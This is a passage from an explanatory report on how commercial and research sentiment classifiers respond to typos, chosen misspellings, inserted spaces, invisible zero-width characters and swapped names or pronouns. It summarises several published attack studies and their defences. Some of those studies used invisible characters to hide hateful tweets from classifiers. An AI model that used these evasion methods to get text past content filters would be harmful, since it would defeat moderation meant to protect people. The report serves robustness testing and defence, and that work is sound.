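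An older model with a fixed word list started at only 79.2% accuracy, but it still scored 58.6% after one chosen edit, well above BERT. Such a model replaces almost every misspelling of "beautiful" with the same placeholder, so a search for a harmful misspelling has few different results to try. A model with word pieces keeps more information after an ordinary typo, but each misspelling can produce a new set of tokens, and one of those sets may well change the prediction.

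#### Chosen edits on the commercial services

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested deliberately chosen edits on sentiment-analysis services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. The researchers used IMDB film reviews averaging 216 words. Their program found the words that most affected each review's score and altered them slightly. The edited text also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate language model.

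These are the results, in per cent:

| Service | Accuracy before editing | Labels changed | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 85.3 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
| IBM | 89.6 | 97.1 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft | 89.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Amazon | 75.3 | 100 | 1.2 |

To change a label, the program altered about three words of an average review for Amazon (1.2%), four for Google, 12 for Microsoft and 19 for IBM. The services were similarly vulnerable on a second collection, made up of Rotten Tomatoes snippets of about 32 words, where the program changed between 86.9% and 98.8% of labels by altering one or two words in a typical snippet.

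The program changed fewer labels at Google than at IBM, but it also altered far fewer words there, so the result doesn't show that Google's service was the most robust. The label changes may also be less dramatic than they sound. In their analysis of scores, Li and colleagues treated scores below zero on Google's and IBM's scales as negative and scores above zero as positive. A customer who counted scores between −0.25 and +0.25 as neutral would have seen some of the edited reviews become neutral instead of positive.

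Misspellings also don't account for all of the successes. The program sometimes replaced a whole word with one of similar meaning, such as "foolish" with "silly", though less often than it made most other edits. It also put spaces inside words, which was its most common edit at Microsoft and Amazon, the two services where it changed every label. At IBM its most common edit was substituting a character, as in "terrib1e", so the 97.1% success rate there is better evidence about spelling than the 100% rates at Microsoft and Amazon.

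Li and colleagues found good evidence that edits of this kind seldom alter a reader's judgement. They showed 500 unedited and 500 edited texts to 297 paid online workers and collected about three judgements of each text. The workers gave 95.5% of the unedited texts and 94.9% of the edited ones their original label, and spotted only 30% of the inserted errors. The result is not specific to the four services, because the sample mixed film reviews with online comments from another part of the study, and half of the edited texts came from tests on the researchers' own models.

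#### How much the choosing matters

For comparison, Li and colleagues edited 10% of the words in each text at random. This changed only 0.8% to 2.7% of the labels, whereas edits chosen by their program changed 80.2% to 95.2%. They tested three models they had trained themselves, not the commercial services, and the program could inspect those models' inner workings when choosing its edits. The gap may therefore not be the same for Google's or Amazon's services.

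The random edits in the CheckList study affected the services at a higher rate than those in the study by Li and colleagues, although each edit was a single swap of letters. This may be partly because CheckList used three labels, so a score could cross either of two cut-offs, while Li and colleagues used two labels. Ribeiro and colleagues also reported the tests with high failure rates, and their texts were tweets.

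*TextBugger* also reports two tests that fall between random edits and edits fully chosen for their effect on the services. The first used DeepWordBug, an earlier program that selects influential words but picks the alteration at random. By altering 10% of the words in the IMDB reviews, it changed 34.5% of labels at IBM, 43.6% at Google, 56.3% at Microsoft and 68.1% at Amazon. In the second test, the researchers chose edits for their effect on their own models rather than on the services. When they sent the edited reviews to the four services, 14.5% to 31.4% of the labels were wrong. Many of the errors thus seem to come from altering words that carry sentiment, which a careless typist will sometimes do by accident.

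The rates for random edits matter most to most customers. A hotel guest writing a complaint has no reason to look for spellings that make it score as praise, and no practical way to find them. The rates for chosen edits matter when writers gain from a particular score, for example if a website ranks products by the sentiment of their reviews. Pruthi and colleagues point out that spammers have long misspelled words to get past email filters.

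The vendors told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions. Typos still affected Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's services when Ribeiro and colleagues tested them in November 2019, nine months after Li and colleagues' paper appeared.

### Typos in recent tests

The newest measurements of typos in sentiment classifiers come from Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They trained several models on 24,000 film-review sentences without added typos, and then tested them on sentences with simulated typing mistakes. The typo rate presumably refers to words, because no classifier could do this well with 40% of the letters wrong. Accuracy is in per cent:

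| Typo rate | BERT | RoBERTa | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 93.9 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 |

RoBERTa lost less accuracy than BERT at every typo rate, which is consistent with its lower failure rate in the CheckList study. Both models are several years older than this test, so the results apply to an established type of classifier, not to the latest language models.

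The fall in accuracy can be smaller than the failure rate, which is the share of sentences whose label changes, because some labels change from wrong to right. At a typo rate of 5%, BERT's accuracy fell by 2.4 points. That could happen if 3.7% of the sentences went from a right label to a wrong one and 1.3% went from wrong to right, which would make the failure rate 5%.

The third model, PIXEL, uses no tokens. It works from an image of the text divided into small patches, so a typo changes only the patches where it occurs. At a typo rate of 40%, the number of tokens BERT needed for a sentence rose by 29.8%, while the number of patches fell by about 1%. PIXEL lost only 3 points of accuracy at that rate. This supports the view that broken tokens cause much of the harm, although Tang and colleagues note that the models also differ in other ways. PIXEL is not ready to replace BERT, because it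 was 7 points less accurate on clean text. Its training was also unreliable. In a separate series of ten training runs on film reviews, two produced models that were only about 68% accurate.

Simulated typos may harm a model's performance more than real ones do. People tend to repeat the same mistakes and abbreviations, so common misspellings often appear in a model's training text. A random swap of letters may produce a string that the model was never trained on. Sperduti and Moreo describe several studies in which simulated typos did more damage than real ones, at least in question answering and in sorting texts by topic.

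*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine language models on real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The misspellings lowered the models' performance by an average of 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points across six languages and three tasks, none of which was sentiment analysis. Real typos may affect a current commercial sentiment service by a similar amount, but this is a guess.

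Figures measured in English may not hold for reviews in other languages. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), typos reduced the performance of general-purpose language models least in English and considerably more in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali.

### Spelling correction

One remedy is to correct the spelling before sending a text to the service. Li and colleagues tried this on their edited IMDB reviews with a spelling checker from Microsoft. The share of successful edits fell from 70.1% to 22.2% at Google, from 97.1% to 27.1% at IBM, from 100% to 32.2% at Microsoft and from 100% to 20.8% at Amazon. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, as expected, since replacements such as "silly" are correctly spelled. However, the program that made the edits seems to have chosen them before the checker was in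 place. If it had taken the checker into account, its edits would probably have succeeded more often.

Pruthi and colleagues ran this harder test on BERT. Their corrector represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Terrible" and "terrbile" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. Adding, dropping or substituting a letter does change the representation, and the corrector then has to infer the word from the changed representation and the rest of the sentence.

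With the corrector, a chosen swap no longer reduced accuracy. When the search could use any of the four kinds of edit, accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 45.8% without correction and 67.0% with After the Deadline, a freely available spelling checker. *NeuSpell* (2020), a later set of correction tools, did better than the corrector in most of the same tests.

BERT's accuracy after a chosen edit was 75.0% when the corrector replaced any word it could not identify with the neutral word "a". A version with a second, larger vocabulary made fewer mistakes (6.9 per 100 words instead of 10.6), but BERT's accuracy was slightly lower, at 73.0%. A larger vocabulary allows more possible corrections, so a search has more chances to find a harmful one. A customer worried only about ordinary typing errors is probably better off with the corrector that makes fewer mistakes.

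Correction also lowers accuracy on text that has no typos. The version that reached 75.0% reduced BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%. This is almost as large as the 2.4-point drop that a 5% typo rate caused for BERT in the test by Tang and colleagues, so for a customer whose texts contain few typos, such a corrector could lower accuracy more than it raises it. A milder version, which left unidentified words unchanged, lowered accuracy on clean text by only half a point but gave less protection, with 68.0% accuracy after a chosen edit.

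Names are a particular problem for spelling correctors. On a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the version that inserted "a" reduced accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84% because it altered correctly spelled names. In sentiment analysis, a bad correction could introduce an opinion that nobody expressed, for example by changing "Mr Goode ignored us" to "Mr good ignored us", which adds a word of praise to a complaint.

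Slang, dialect and regional spelling cause similar trouble because they have no single correct form to restore. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", which a system should treat alike without correcting either. A corrector may also shorten "goooood" to "good", removing deliberate emphasis that models can often partly interpret.

Badly garbled words are also risky to correct. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, asking the model to correct each question before answering it raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.0%, but the model sometimes changed a difficult typo to the wrong word. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* suggests that this can be worse than leaving the typo alone, because a wrong word adds false information, whereas nonsense adds almost no information. As a compromise, it proposes that the model correct only words it is confident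 about.

Vendors can also add misspelled examples to the training data, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Pruthi and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy after a chosen edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%. After Li and colleagues retrained their own models in a similar way, the models mislabelled just 11.6% to 28.0% of the edited film reviews. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues tested the retrained models on edits chosen for the old ones, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for new edits, often in words that the training had not covered.

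Customers cannot retrain a hosted service, but they can test how spelling correction would change their own results. They can send a few hundred real texts with and without correction and read those whose labels differ. If most of the differences involve names and slang, the corrector is probably doing more harm than the typos.

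## Spaces, split words and invisible characters

Spelling correction works on words, so the software first has to establish where each word begins and ends. In English the main clue is the space, and a misplaced space can hide a word whose letters are all correct. *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors* (2020) lists missing and stray spaces among the common errors in digital text. It also describes a simple way to split a text into tokens, which is to treat every unbroken run of letters as one word. This is how that method would divide "The food was awful" after four different edits:

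| Edit | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | The food was awful | The, food, was, awful |
| Extra space between words | The same, with two spaces after "The" | The, food, was, awful |
| Space inside a word | The food was aw ful | The, food, was, aw, ful |
| Words run together | The food wasawful | The, food, wasawful |
| Zero-width character inside "awful" | Looks the same as the original | The, food, was, and either two fragments or a string that does not match "awful" |

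Computers store zero-width characters but do not show them on screen. The extra space does not affect this method, but each of the other three edits removes "awful", the only word in the sentence that expresses an opinion.

### Extra spaces, and missing spaces after punctuation

In many language models, the space before a word is part of its token. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "February", which has one token with a leading space and another without, so the model learns separate numbers for each. If a guest leaves out the space after a comma, as in "clean,but noisy", the word "but" may become a different token. A double space may add an extra token. The effect on a sentiment score is probably small, because both forms of a common word appear often in ordinary text.

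A missing space can do more harm at the end of a sentence. Programs that divide text into sentences mostly rely on punctuation, according to *Segment Any Text* (2024), but a full stop alone is not enough, since it also occurs in "3.5" and in web addresses. Moore (2021), in *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates*, says that most such programs allow a break only at a space or a row of dots. They would therefore treat "The room was great.But the staff was unfriendly" as one sentence.

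This matters for services that score sentence by sentence. According to Microsoft's *How to*, a guide to its service, only a whole document can be labelled mixed, and each sentence must be labelled positive, negative or neutral. If the service merges the guest's two sentences, the review can no longer be mixed. Microsoft's example of a single sentence with both opinions, "The room was great, but the staff was unfriendly", might be labelled negative.

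Merging sentences can also change how much each opinion counts. Microsoft describes the overall sentiment as a simple aggregate of the sentence scores. Suppose this aggregate is an average, and a review has two sentences of praise, each with a positive confidence of 0.9, and one complaint with 0.1. The average is 0.63. If the two sentences of praise merge into one that also gets 0.9, the average falls to 0.5, although the words are the same.

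Merging sentences would probably distort Google Cloud's magnitude score. Google Cloud gives each sentence a magnitude between 0 and 1, while the document's magnitude has no upper limit and grows with each expression of emotion. Two emotional sentences could contribute almost 2 to the total, but if they were merged into one, they could contribute no more than 1. A customer who uses high magnitude to tell mixed reviews from neutral ones might then misread a mixed review as neutral.

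Neither vendor's guide explains how the service detects where sentences end. But both services return results for each sentence, so a customer can see whether either has merged two sentences.

Such mergers are probably rare. In over 250,000 words of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text, Moore counted 74 sentence breaks with neither a space nor a row of dots, about one per 3,400 words. A larger collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles had none. Missing capitals caused more trouble than missing spaces. Moore's best program overlooked 144 sentence breaks in the web text, mainly because the next sentence began with a lowercase letter.

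### A space inside a word

The edit that Li and colleagues' program used most often against Microsoft and Amazon was a space inside a word, as in "aw ful". Their general explanation is that software for English separates words at spaces, so an extra space turns one word into two strings that may not carry its sentiment.

That explanation applies to any English classifier, though, and on IBM's service the program substituted characters more often. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe Microsoft's and Amazon's services as sensitive to inserted spaces but give no reason specific to those two.

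One possibility, though only a guess, is that Microsoft's and Amazon's services coped better with altered letters than IBM's did. "Terrib1e" is still a single word, and a model trained on misspelled text may recognise it from the remaining letters. A space is harder to handle because tokens normally stop at a space, so no single token can stand for "aw ful". The second half also looks like the start of a new word. In a vocabulary that stores words with and without a leading space, the "ful" in "aw ful" is a different token from the "ful" at the end of "helpful". A search that tries every kind of edit would then favour spaces at Microsoft and Amazon and substituted characters at IBM.

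The result can be worse if both halves are real words. "Hopeless" is strongly negative, but splitting it in "The situation was hope less" leaves "hope", which many lexicons would count as positive. Li and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by putting spaces only into words of fewer than six letters, although a few of the examples in their paper are longer. Plenty of words were still short enough to attack, including "bad", "awful" and "worst".

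People noticed inserted spaces more easily than any other edit in the study, so inserting them is a poor way to deceive a careful reader. Extra spaces also appear by accident, for instance in scanned documents and text copied from PDF files. No known study has tested how often these accidental spaces change a score, on current services or earlier ones. The only known test of visible spaces on hosted sentiment services, by Li and colleagues in 2019, used deliberately chosen edits and gave no separate success rate for spaces.

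### Words run together

If a guest types "wasawful", a model with a fixed word list treats the whole string as an unknown word. A model that uses word pieces may split it into "was" and "awful", which preserves the opinion, or it may split it in the wrong place.

Hashtags run words together on purpose. Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019), in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation*, collected 12,594 hashtags from tweets and found that just over half contained more than one word. Dividing them is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A hashtag of *r* characters has *r* − 1 places where a space could go, and each place either has one or doesn't, which gives

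2^(r−1) possible divisions.

The 13 letters of "#cutoutthecrap" can be split in 4,096 ways. Capitals would help show where each word starts, but many writers leave them out. Some hashtags should stay whole, such as "#lionhead", the name of a video game company.

Their program shortlists likely ways to split a hashtag and compares them in pairs, using evidence such as how often the resulting words occur together in 1.1 billion tweets. Its first choice was correct for 92.4% of the hashtags in the larger of two tests, compared with an estimated 98.6% for people.

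Maddela and colleagues then measured how dividing hashtags into words affects sentiment analysis, using a research model instead of a commercial service. They compared three treatments of 3,384 tweets whose hashtags the program had divided. Their main measure was average recall, which is the percentage of tweets the model labels correctly in each class (positive, negative and neutral), averaged across the three classes. It was 60.2% with the hashtags removed, 62.3% with each hashtag kept as one word and 64.3% with the hashtags divided.

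The gain from dividing hashtags is small. Plain accuracy was 58.6% with or without it, and across the full test set of 12,284 tweets average recall rose by only half a point. Most tweets don't depend on a hashtag for their sentiment. Only 125 of the 3,384 had sentiment words only in their hashtags. In one tweet that did depend on its hashtag, the writer complained that "it's all the same industry" and ended with "#cutoutthecrap". A company that collects posts under a campaign hashtag could have a much higher share of such tweets than a general sample.

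### Zero-width characters

Zero-width characters have legitimate uses, such as marking where a long word may break at the end of a line. Anyone who copies a passage containing them copies them too. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) lists four of the main ones: the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner, the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width no-break space. A program that displays the stored codes will reveal them, and a character count can too. In one example from Pajola and Conti's *Fall of Giants* (2021), Google Translate counted 31 characters in a sentence that appeared to have 16.

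Pajola and Conti tested what these characters do to sentiment scores. They took 1,094 sentences from a collection of hateful tweets and sent them to four hosted sentiment services, first unedited and then with invisible characters added in a lighter and a heavier version. A person would see no difference between the three. The table gives the median negativity, where higher means more negative:

| Service | Unedited | Lighter edit | Heavier edit |
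|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The services use different scales, so Microsoft's larger fall does not prove that its service was less stable than Google's. If Google's figure is its usual score without the minus sign, the median went from −0.5 to −0.2, which would change a label from negative to neutral at the common cut-off of −0.25. Microsoft's confidence scores for the three labels add up to 1, so a sentence with a confidence of 0.05 for negative must have scored higher for positive or neutral. This was true of at least half the sentences. Amazon's unchanged median is reassuring, although individual scores could have moved up and down without changing it.

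Pajola and Conti aimed these edits at negative words, which they identified with VADER, a free sentiment tool. They did not query the four services to find the most damaging version. A single invisible character copied into text by accident would usually land in a less important word and do less harm.

#### Why some models are immune

Pajola and Conti also trained models of their own on tweets, which helps to explain the differences between the services. Four of these were neural networks that differed in two respects: whether they read words or single characters, and whether they discarded unknown items or replaced them with a placeholder. The table shows the percentage of negative tweets that each model mislabelled as positive:

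| Unit | Unknown items | Unedited | Lighter edit | Heavier edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | discarded | 6.9 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| Words | placeholder | 6.3 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Characters | discarded | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Characters | placeholder | 7.6 | 12.5 | 21.3 |

One invisible character inside "hate" makes the whole word unknown to a model that processes text word by word. Adding more to the same word has no further effect, so the heavier edit did no more damage than the lighter one. A model that processes text character by character still receives h, a, t and e. If it replaces each invisible character with a placeholder, the placeholders separate the letters, and more of them do more harm. The edit has no effect if the model discards invisible characters, because the original word remains.

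In that case the error rate should have stayed at 5.3%, but it fell to 3.7%, and the paper does not explain why. The script that edited the tweets may have made other small changes when it split and rejoined them.

Reading characters does not by itself protect a model. A simpler model in the study counted runs of one to five characters, and its error rate rose from 12.1% to 29.6% under the heavier edit. An invisible character inside "hate" breaks up that run, so the model loses its best evidence even if it ignores the added character. The immune network was slightly less accurate on ordinary tweets than the two that read words, at 81.5% compared with about 84%.

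Amazon's results resemble those of the immune network, but Amazon could equally be deleting invisible characters before its model receives the text. Visible spaces worked well against Amazon's service in Li and colleagues' experiment, so it is not robust to spacing changes in general. Pajola and Conti informed all four companies of their findings. No later test of the four services with invisible characters is known.

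### Cleaning the input

A customer can remove invisible characters before sending a text to a service. Pajola and Conti demonstrated this on VADER. Both edits lowered its median negativity for the same sentences from 0.35 to zero, and deleting the added characters restored the original distribution of scores.

They did not publish the same check for the four commercial services, but the remedy should work on them too. Deleting the added characters restores the original text exactly, and a service should give the same text the same score unless the vendor has changed the model in the meantime.

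It is hard to know which characters to delete. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three. A script that removes only the four best-known zero-width characters would miss most of these, while one that removes every control character would also delete tabs and line breaks, joining the words they separate.

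A text-cleaning script should delete a zero-width character inside a word, because replacing it with an ordinary space would turn "awful" into "aw ful". Tabs, line breaks and non-breaking spaces do separate words, so the script should replace them with ordinary spaces and then reduce any run of spaces to one.

Deleting zero-width characters, even carefully, damages some texts. Pajola and Conti reason that normal English sentences should not contain these characters, but emojis sometimes do. The "mending heart" emoji is a heart and a bandage linked by a zero-width joiner, and without the joiner it becomes two separate symbols. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words. A customer with such texts needs a list of exceptions.

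Repairing "aw ful" or "wasawful" requires a program that can infer which words the writer intended. Standardising spaces doesn't help, because the first contains an ordinary space and the second contains none. An ordinary spelling checker may be enough for split words. In Li and colleagues' test on film reviews, Microsoft's checker corrected inserted spaces more often than any other type of edit.

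Adding a space after every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark that lacks one would do far more harm than good. The web text that Moore studied had 1,590 such places, but only 70 were sentence breaks. Most of the others were in things like decimals, abbreviations, file names and web addresses. Moore's program first used patterns to exclude these, then estimated from newspaper text how likely a space was at each remaining place. It found 43 more sentence breaks than before and added 11 false ones, reducing total errors from 474 to 442.

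## Pronouns and names

If replacing "he" with "she" in a review changes the score, the reason is something the model learned about the two words. The replacement introduces no misspelling or stray space, and both pronouns are so common that practically every model has a token for each.

Suppose a firm trains a simple word-counting classifier on hotel reviews in which "she" occurs in 6% of the positive reviews and 4% of the negative ones, while "he" occurs in 5% of both. The classifier treats each word as separate evidence. When it finds "she", it multiplies the odds that the review is positive by 6/4 = 1.5. When it finds "he", it multiplies them by 5/5 = 1, so the odds stay the same. If the other words are evenly balanced, "she" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.50 to 0.60. If the other words already make that probability 0.95, "she" raises it only to 0.97. A pronoun therefore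 affects the score most when the text contains little other evidence of sentiment.

A neural network can learn the same association from the same reviews, although it does not multiply odds in this way. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell describe in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) how a model can also attach negative sentiment to a name because people often mention its owner in negative contexts. Their sentiment model scored "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.1 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.6, although both express the same dislike.

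The association can also come from outside the labelled examples. Many models start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other in huge collections of text. Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), an article on a technology news site, describes a Princeton study of embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. In those embeddings, names common among Black Americans were strongly associated with unpleasant words before anyone had trained a sentiment classifier on them.

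### Consistent differences and scatter

Matched pairs isolate the effect of the word for a person. For each pair, the tester subtracts one score from the other:

d = s(sentence with "she") − s(sentence with "he").

A positive d means that the service rated the sentence about a woman more positively. One pair says little, because the difference may go the other way in the next sentence. These invented scores show two services that behave very differently:

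| Sentence | A: she | A: he | A: d | B: she | B: he | B: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … fixed the shower | 0.42 | 0.39 | +0.03 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| … answered the phone | 0.08 | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| … was late again | −0.37 | −0.40 | +0.03 | −0.20 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| … lost my booking | −0.58 | −0.60 | +0.02 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Average | | | +0.03 | | | 0.00 |

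Service A gives the female version of every pair a slightly higher score. Service B shows no average difference between the sexes, but changing the pronoun moves its score by a quarter of a point in one direction or the other. With a tolerance of 0.1, A passes an invariance test on all four pairs and B fails on all four. But if a hotel used A to compare reviews of its male and female receptionists, the result would be skewed however many reviews it collected, whereas B's errors would tend to cancel out.

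Researchers usually look for a consistent difference with a paired t-test, which computes

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n),

where n is the number of pairs. Here t is about 7 for A and 0 for B. A large t shows that a difference is consistent, which is not the same as large, and a service with wild scatter can come out of the test looking unbiased.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

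The largest comparison of this kind covered research systems, not commercial services. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven sentence templates and filled them in to make 8,640 sentences, which they named the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven templates contain an emotion word:

- Ellen feels furious.
- The situation makes my uncle feel miserable.
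- I made Jamel feel glad.
- This woman made me feel anxious.
- Roger found himself in a horrible situation.
- My aunt told us all about the recent hilarious events.
- The conversation with Latoya was gloomy.

The other four are neutral:

- I saw Malik in the market.
- I talked to my girlfriend yesterday.
- Katie goes to the school in our neighborhood.
- He has two children.

Each template refers to a person in 60 different ways. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other twenty form ten female-male pairs, such as "she" and "he", "my sister" and "my brother", and "my mom" and "my dad". The emotion words express anger, fear, joy or sadness, with five words of varying strength for each. A template with an emotion word yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, and one without an emotion word yields 60.

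The systems came from SemEval-2018, a competition in which research teams build software for set language tasks. Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions. Each predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a tweet expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive it was overall (its valence). The teams also had to run their systems on a second set of sentences without being told where they came from. They learned only after the competition that this set tested for bias, so they could not have prepared for it.

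For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores from each submission. Most pairs set one phrase against its counterpart, and the rest set the average for the female names against the average for the male names. For race, they compared 144 pairs of averages, with twenty names on each side. Because they ran 438 tests in all, they counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce it less than about once in 9,000 times. The table shows how many submissions fell into each group:

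| Task | Gender: no significant difference | Higher for women | Higher for men | Race: no significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

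The valence task is the closest to what Google or Microsoft sells. Only 5 of the 36 submissions showed no significant gender difference on it, and only 3 showed no significant race difference. Most submissions scored sentences about women as more positive than those about men, and sentences with European American names as more positive than those with African American names. For race, the pattern holds throughout the table, where most submissions also scored sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness and lower for joy.

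The differences were small. When the sentence about a woman received the higher valence score in a pair, the gap averaged 0.020, and when it received the lower score, the gap averaged 0.014. For race, the average gaps were 0.003 when the African American names scored higher and 0.009 when they scored lower. The race figures are smaller partly because each compares averages over twenty names, which removes most of the variation between individual names. The largest gap in any single gender pair was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that each of their sentences contains only one word for a person, whereas a real text may contain several, and the effects could add up.

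The CheckList study counted only changes of at least a tenth of a point as failures, so a typical submission would have passed that test on most of these pairs even though it favoured one group almost every time. By contrast, the 12 submissions with no significant gender difference on the anger task had average gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as those of the submissions that did show one. They resemble service B in the invented table. Most submissions without a significant difference also did badly on the ordinary tweets, which suggests that the lack of a difference was often due to noisy scoring rather than fairness.

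When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the neutral sentences, 31 of the 36 valence submissions showed no significant gender difference, and the other five favoured women. The lack of significant differences is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears, because each submission had only 44 pairs instead of 1,584. The average gaps were slightly larger than before, as expected from the arithmetic with "she" for sentences with no other evidence of sentiment.

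The organisers' own baseline system learned only from the individual words in the training tweets. Its scores also showed small differences, so some of the bias was in the tweets. But on valence it gave slightly higher scores to African American names, the opposite of what 29 submissions did. The higher scores for European American names therefore probably came from the embeddings and lexicons that the teams added, although the learning method can also strengthen or reverse a bias in the data.

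### Are the sentences too artificial?

The test sentences are unlike real reviews. No hotel review consists of "Ellen feels furious", for example. There are also only eleven templates, all short, and their wording is somewhat arbitrary. If the result depends on that wording, it reflects the templates more than the systems.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this by rewording the seven templates with emotion words in 40 ways that kept the meaning. For example, "The situation makes Ellen feel sad" became "Ellen is feeling sad due to the situation." They trained RoBERTa on data from the same competition and ran a separate t-test for gender on each template. In 13 of the 40 cases, the reworded template gave a different result from the original. Nine changed from favouring men to no significant difference, three from no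 significant difference to favouring men, and one from favouring men to favouring women. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) covers more models and more varied rewordings, and its findings are consistent with these.

A third is a high share for changes that should not matter, so ranking systems by a handful of templates is unreliable. The direction of the bias was more consistent. The model favoured men in 28 of the 40 reworded templates, showed no significant difference in 11 and favoured women in one. Most of the competition's valence submissions, by contrast, leaned towards women, so we cannot infer the direction of a commercial service's bias from research systems.

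One defence of simple sentences is that they isolate the effect of the name. In a long review, changing a name may disturb something else, such as an allusion or a joke, but in "I saw Malik in the market" only the name can explain a change in score. A difference between the scores for Malik and Roger is an error, even in a sentence this simple. However, the templates cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur in real reviews.

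### Matched pairs from real text

Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google took 4,000 comments from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each with the names of well-known controversial people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names for the same comment averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the collection of comments.

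That figure compares the extremes. The standard deviation across names was 0.07 to 0.08, so two names picked at random would typically differ by about √2 × 0.07 = 0.10. Ordinary names would probably differ by less, since the researchers chose controversial people to find strong associations. The paper does not name the sentiment model, so its results cannot be treated as a test of Google's commercial service.

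Changing a person's gender throughout a review is harder than replacing one pronoun with a name, because all the references to that person must agree. A review that introduces "Julia" and then refers to "his knowledge" makes no sense. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) automates these consistent changes. Its program finds the names in a text and identifies which other words refer to the same person. It discards the text unless it finds exactly one person and can replace every reference. It then replaces the name, the pronouns and nouns like "guy" with blanks, and fills them using 30 common American names for men and 30 for women, along with the matching pronouns and nouns. If a male and a female version of the same text get different labels, the program records the pair as a failure.

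Asyrofi and colleagues tried this on five language models, training each separately on film reviews and on tweets. These too were research models. The only labels were positive and negative.

| Model | Accuracy on film reviews (%) | Failing pairs, film reviews | Accuracy on tweets (%) | Failing pairs, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.1 | 7,723 | 83.5 | 14,373 |
| RoBERTa | 92.8 | 8,051 | 86.2 | 29,167 |
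| ALBERT | 89.5 | 14,966 | 83.0 | 15,735 |
| Muppet | 95.3 | 5,747 | 85.7 | 51,569 |
| ELECTRA | 91.2 | 5,862 | 84.4 | 13,573 |

More accurate models were not reliably more stable. Muppet was the second most accurate model on tweets but had by far the most failing pairs there, though it had the fewest on film reviews.

These figures are counts rather than failure rates, and they make the problem look worse than it is. A single review with 30 male and 30 female versions gives 900 pairs, so BERT's 7,723 failures on film reviews could come from nine such reviews or from thousands. The program made 153,866 versions of 3,015 film reviews. If half the versions of each review were male, there were at least two million pairs, and on average the five models failed on at most about 0.4% of them. The same calculation for tweets gives a maximum of about 4.4%. The difference may arise because a name is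 a larger part of a tweet than of a film review.

BiasFinder mainly claims to find more failures than earlier methods. On the models trained on film reviews, it found 42,349 failing pairs, compared with 22,942 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 4,530 for another program, MT-NLP. On the models trained on tweets, it found 124,417, compared with 2,110 for the corpus and 4,028 for MT-NLP. These differences partly reflect the number of sentences tried. The corpus's 8,400 template sentences with emotion words form 126,000 pairs per model. About 3.6% of these pairs failed on the film-review models, a much higher share than in the real reviews, but only 0.3% failed on the tweet models, a lower share than in the real tweets. Testing with template sentences can therefore overstate or understate a model's instability.

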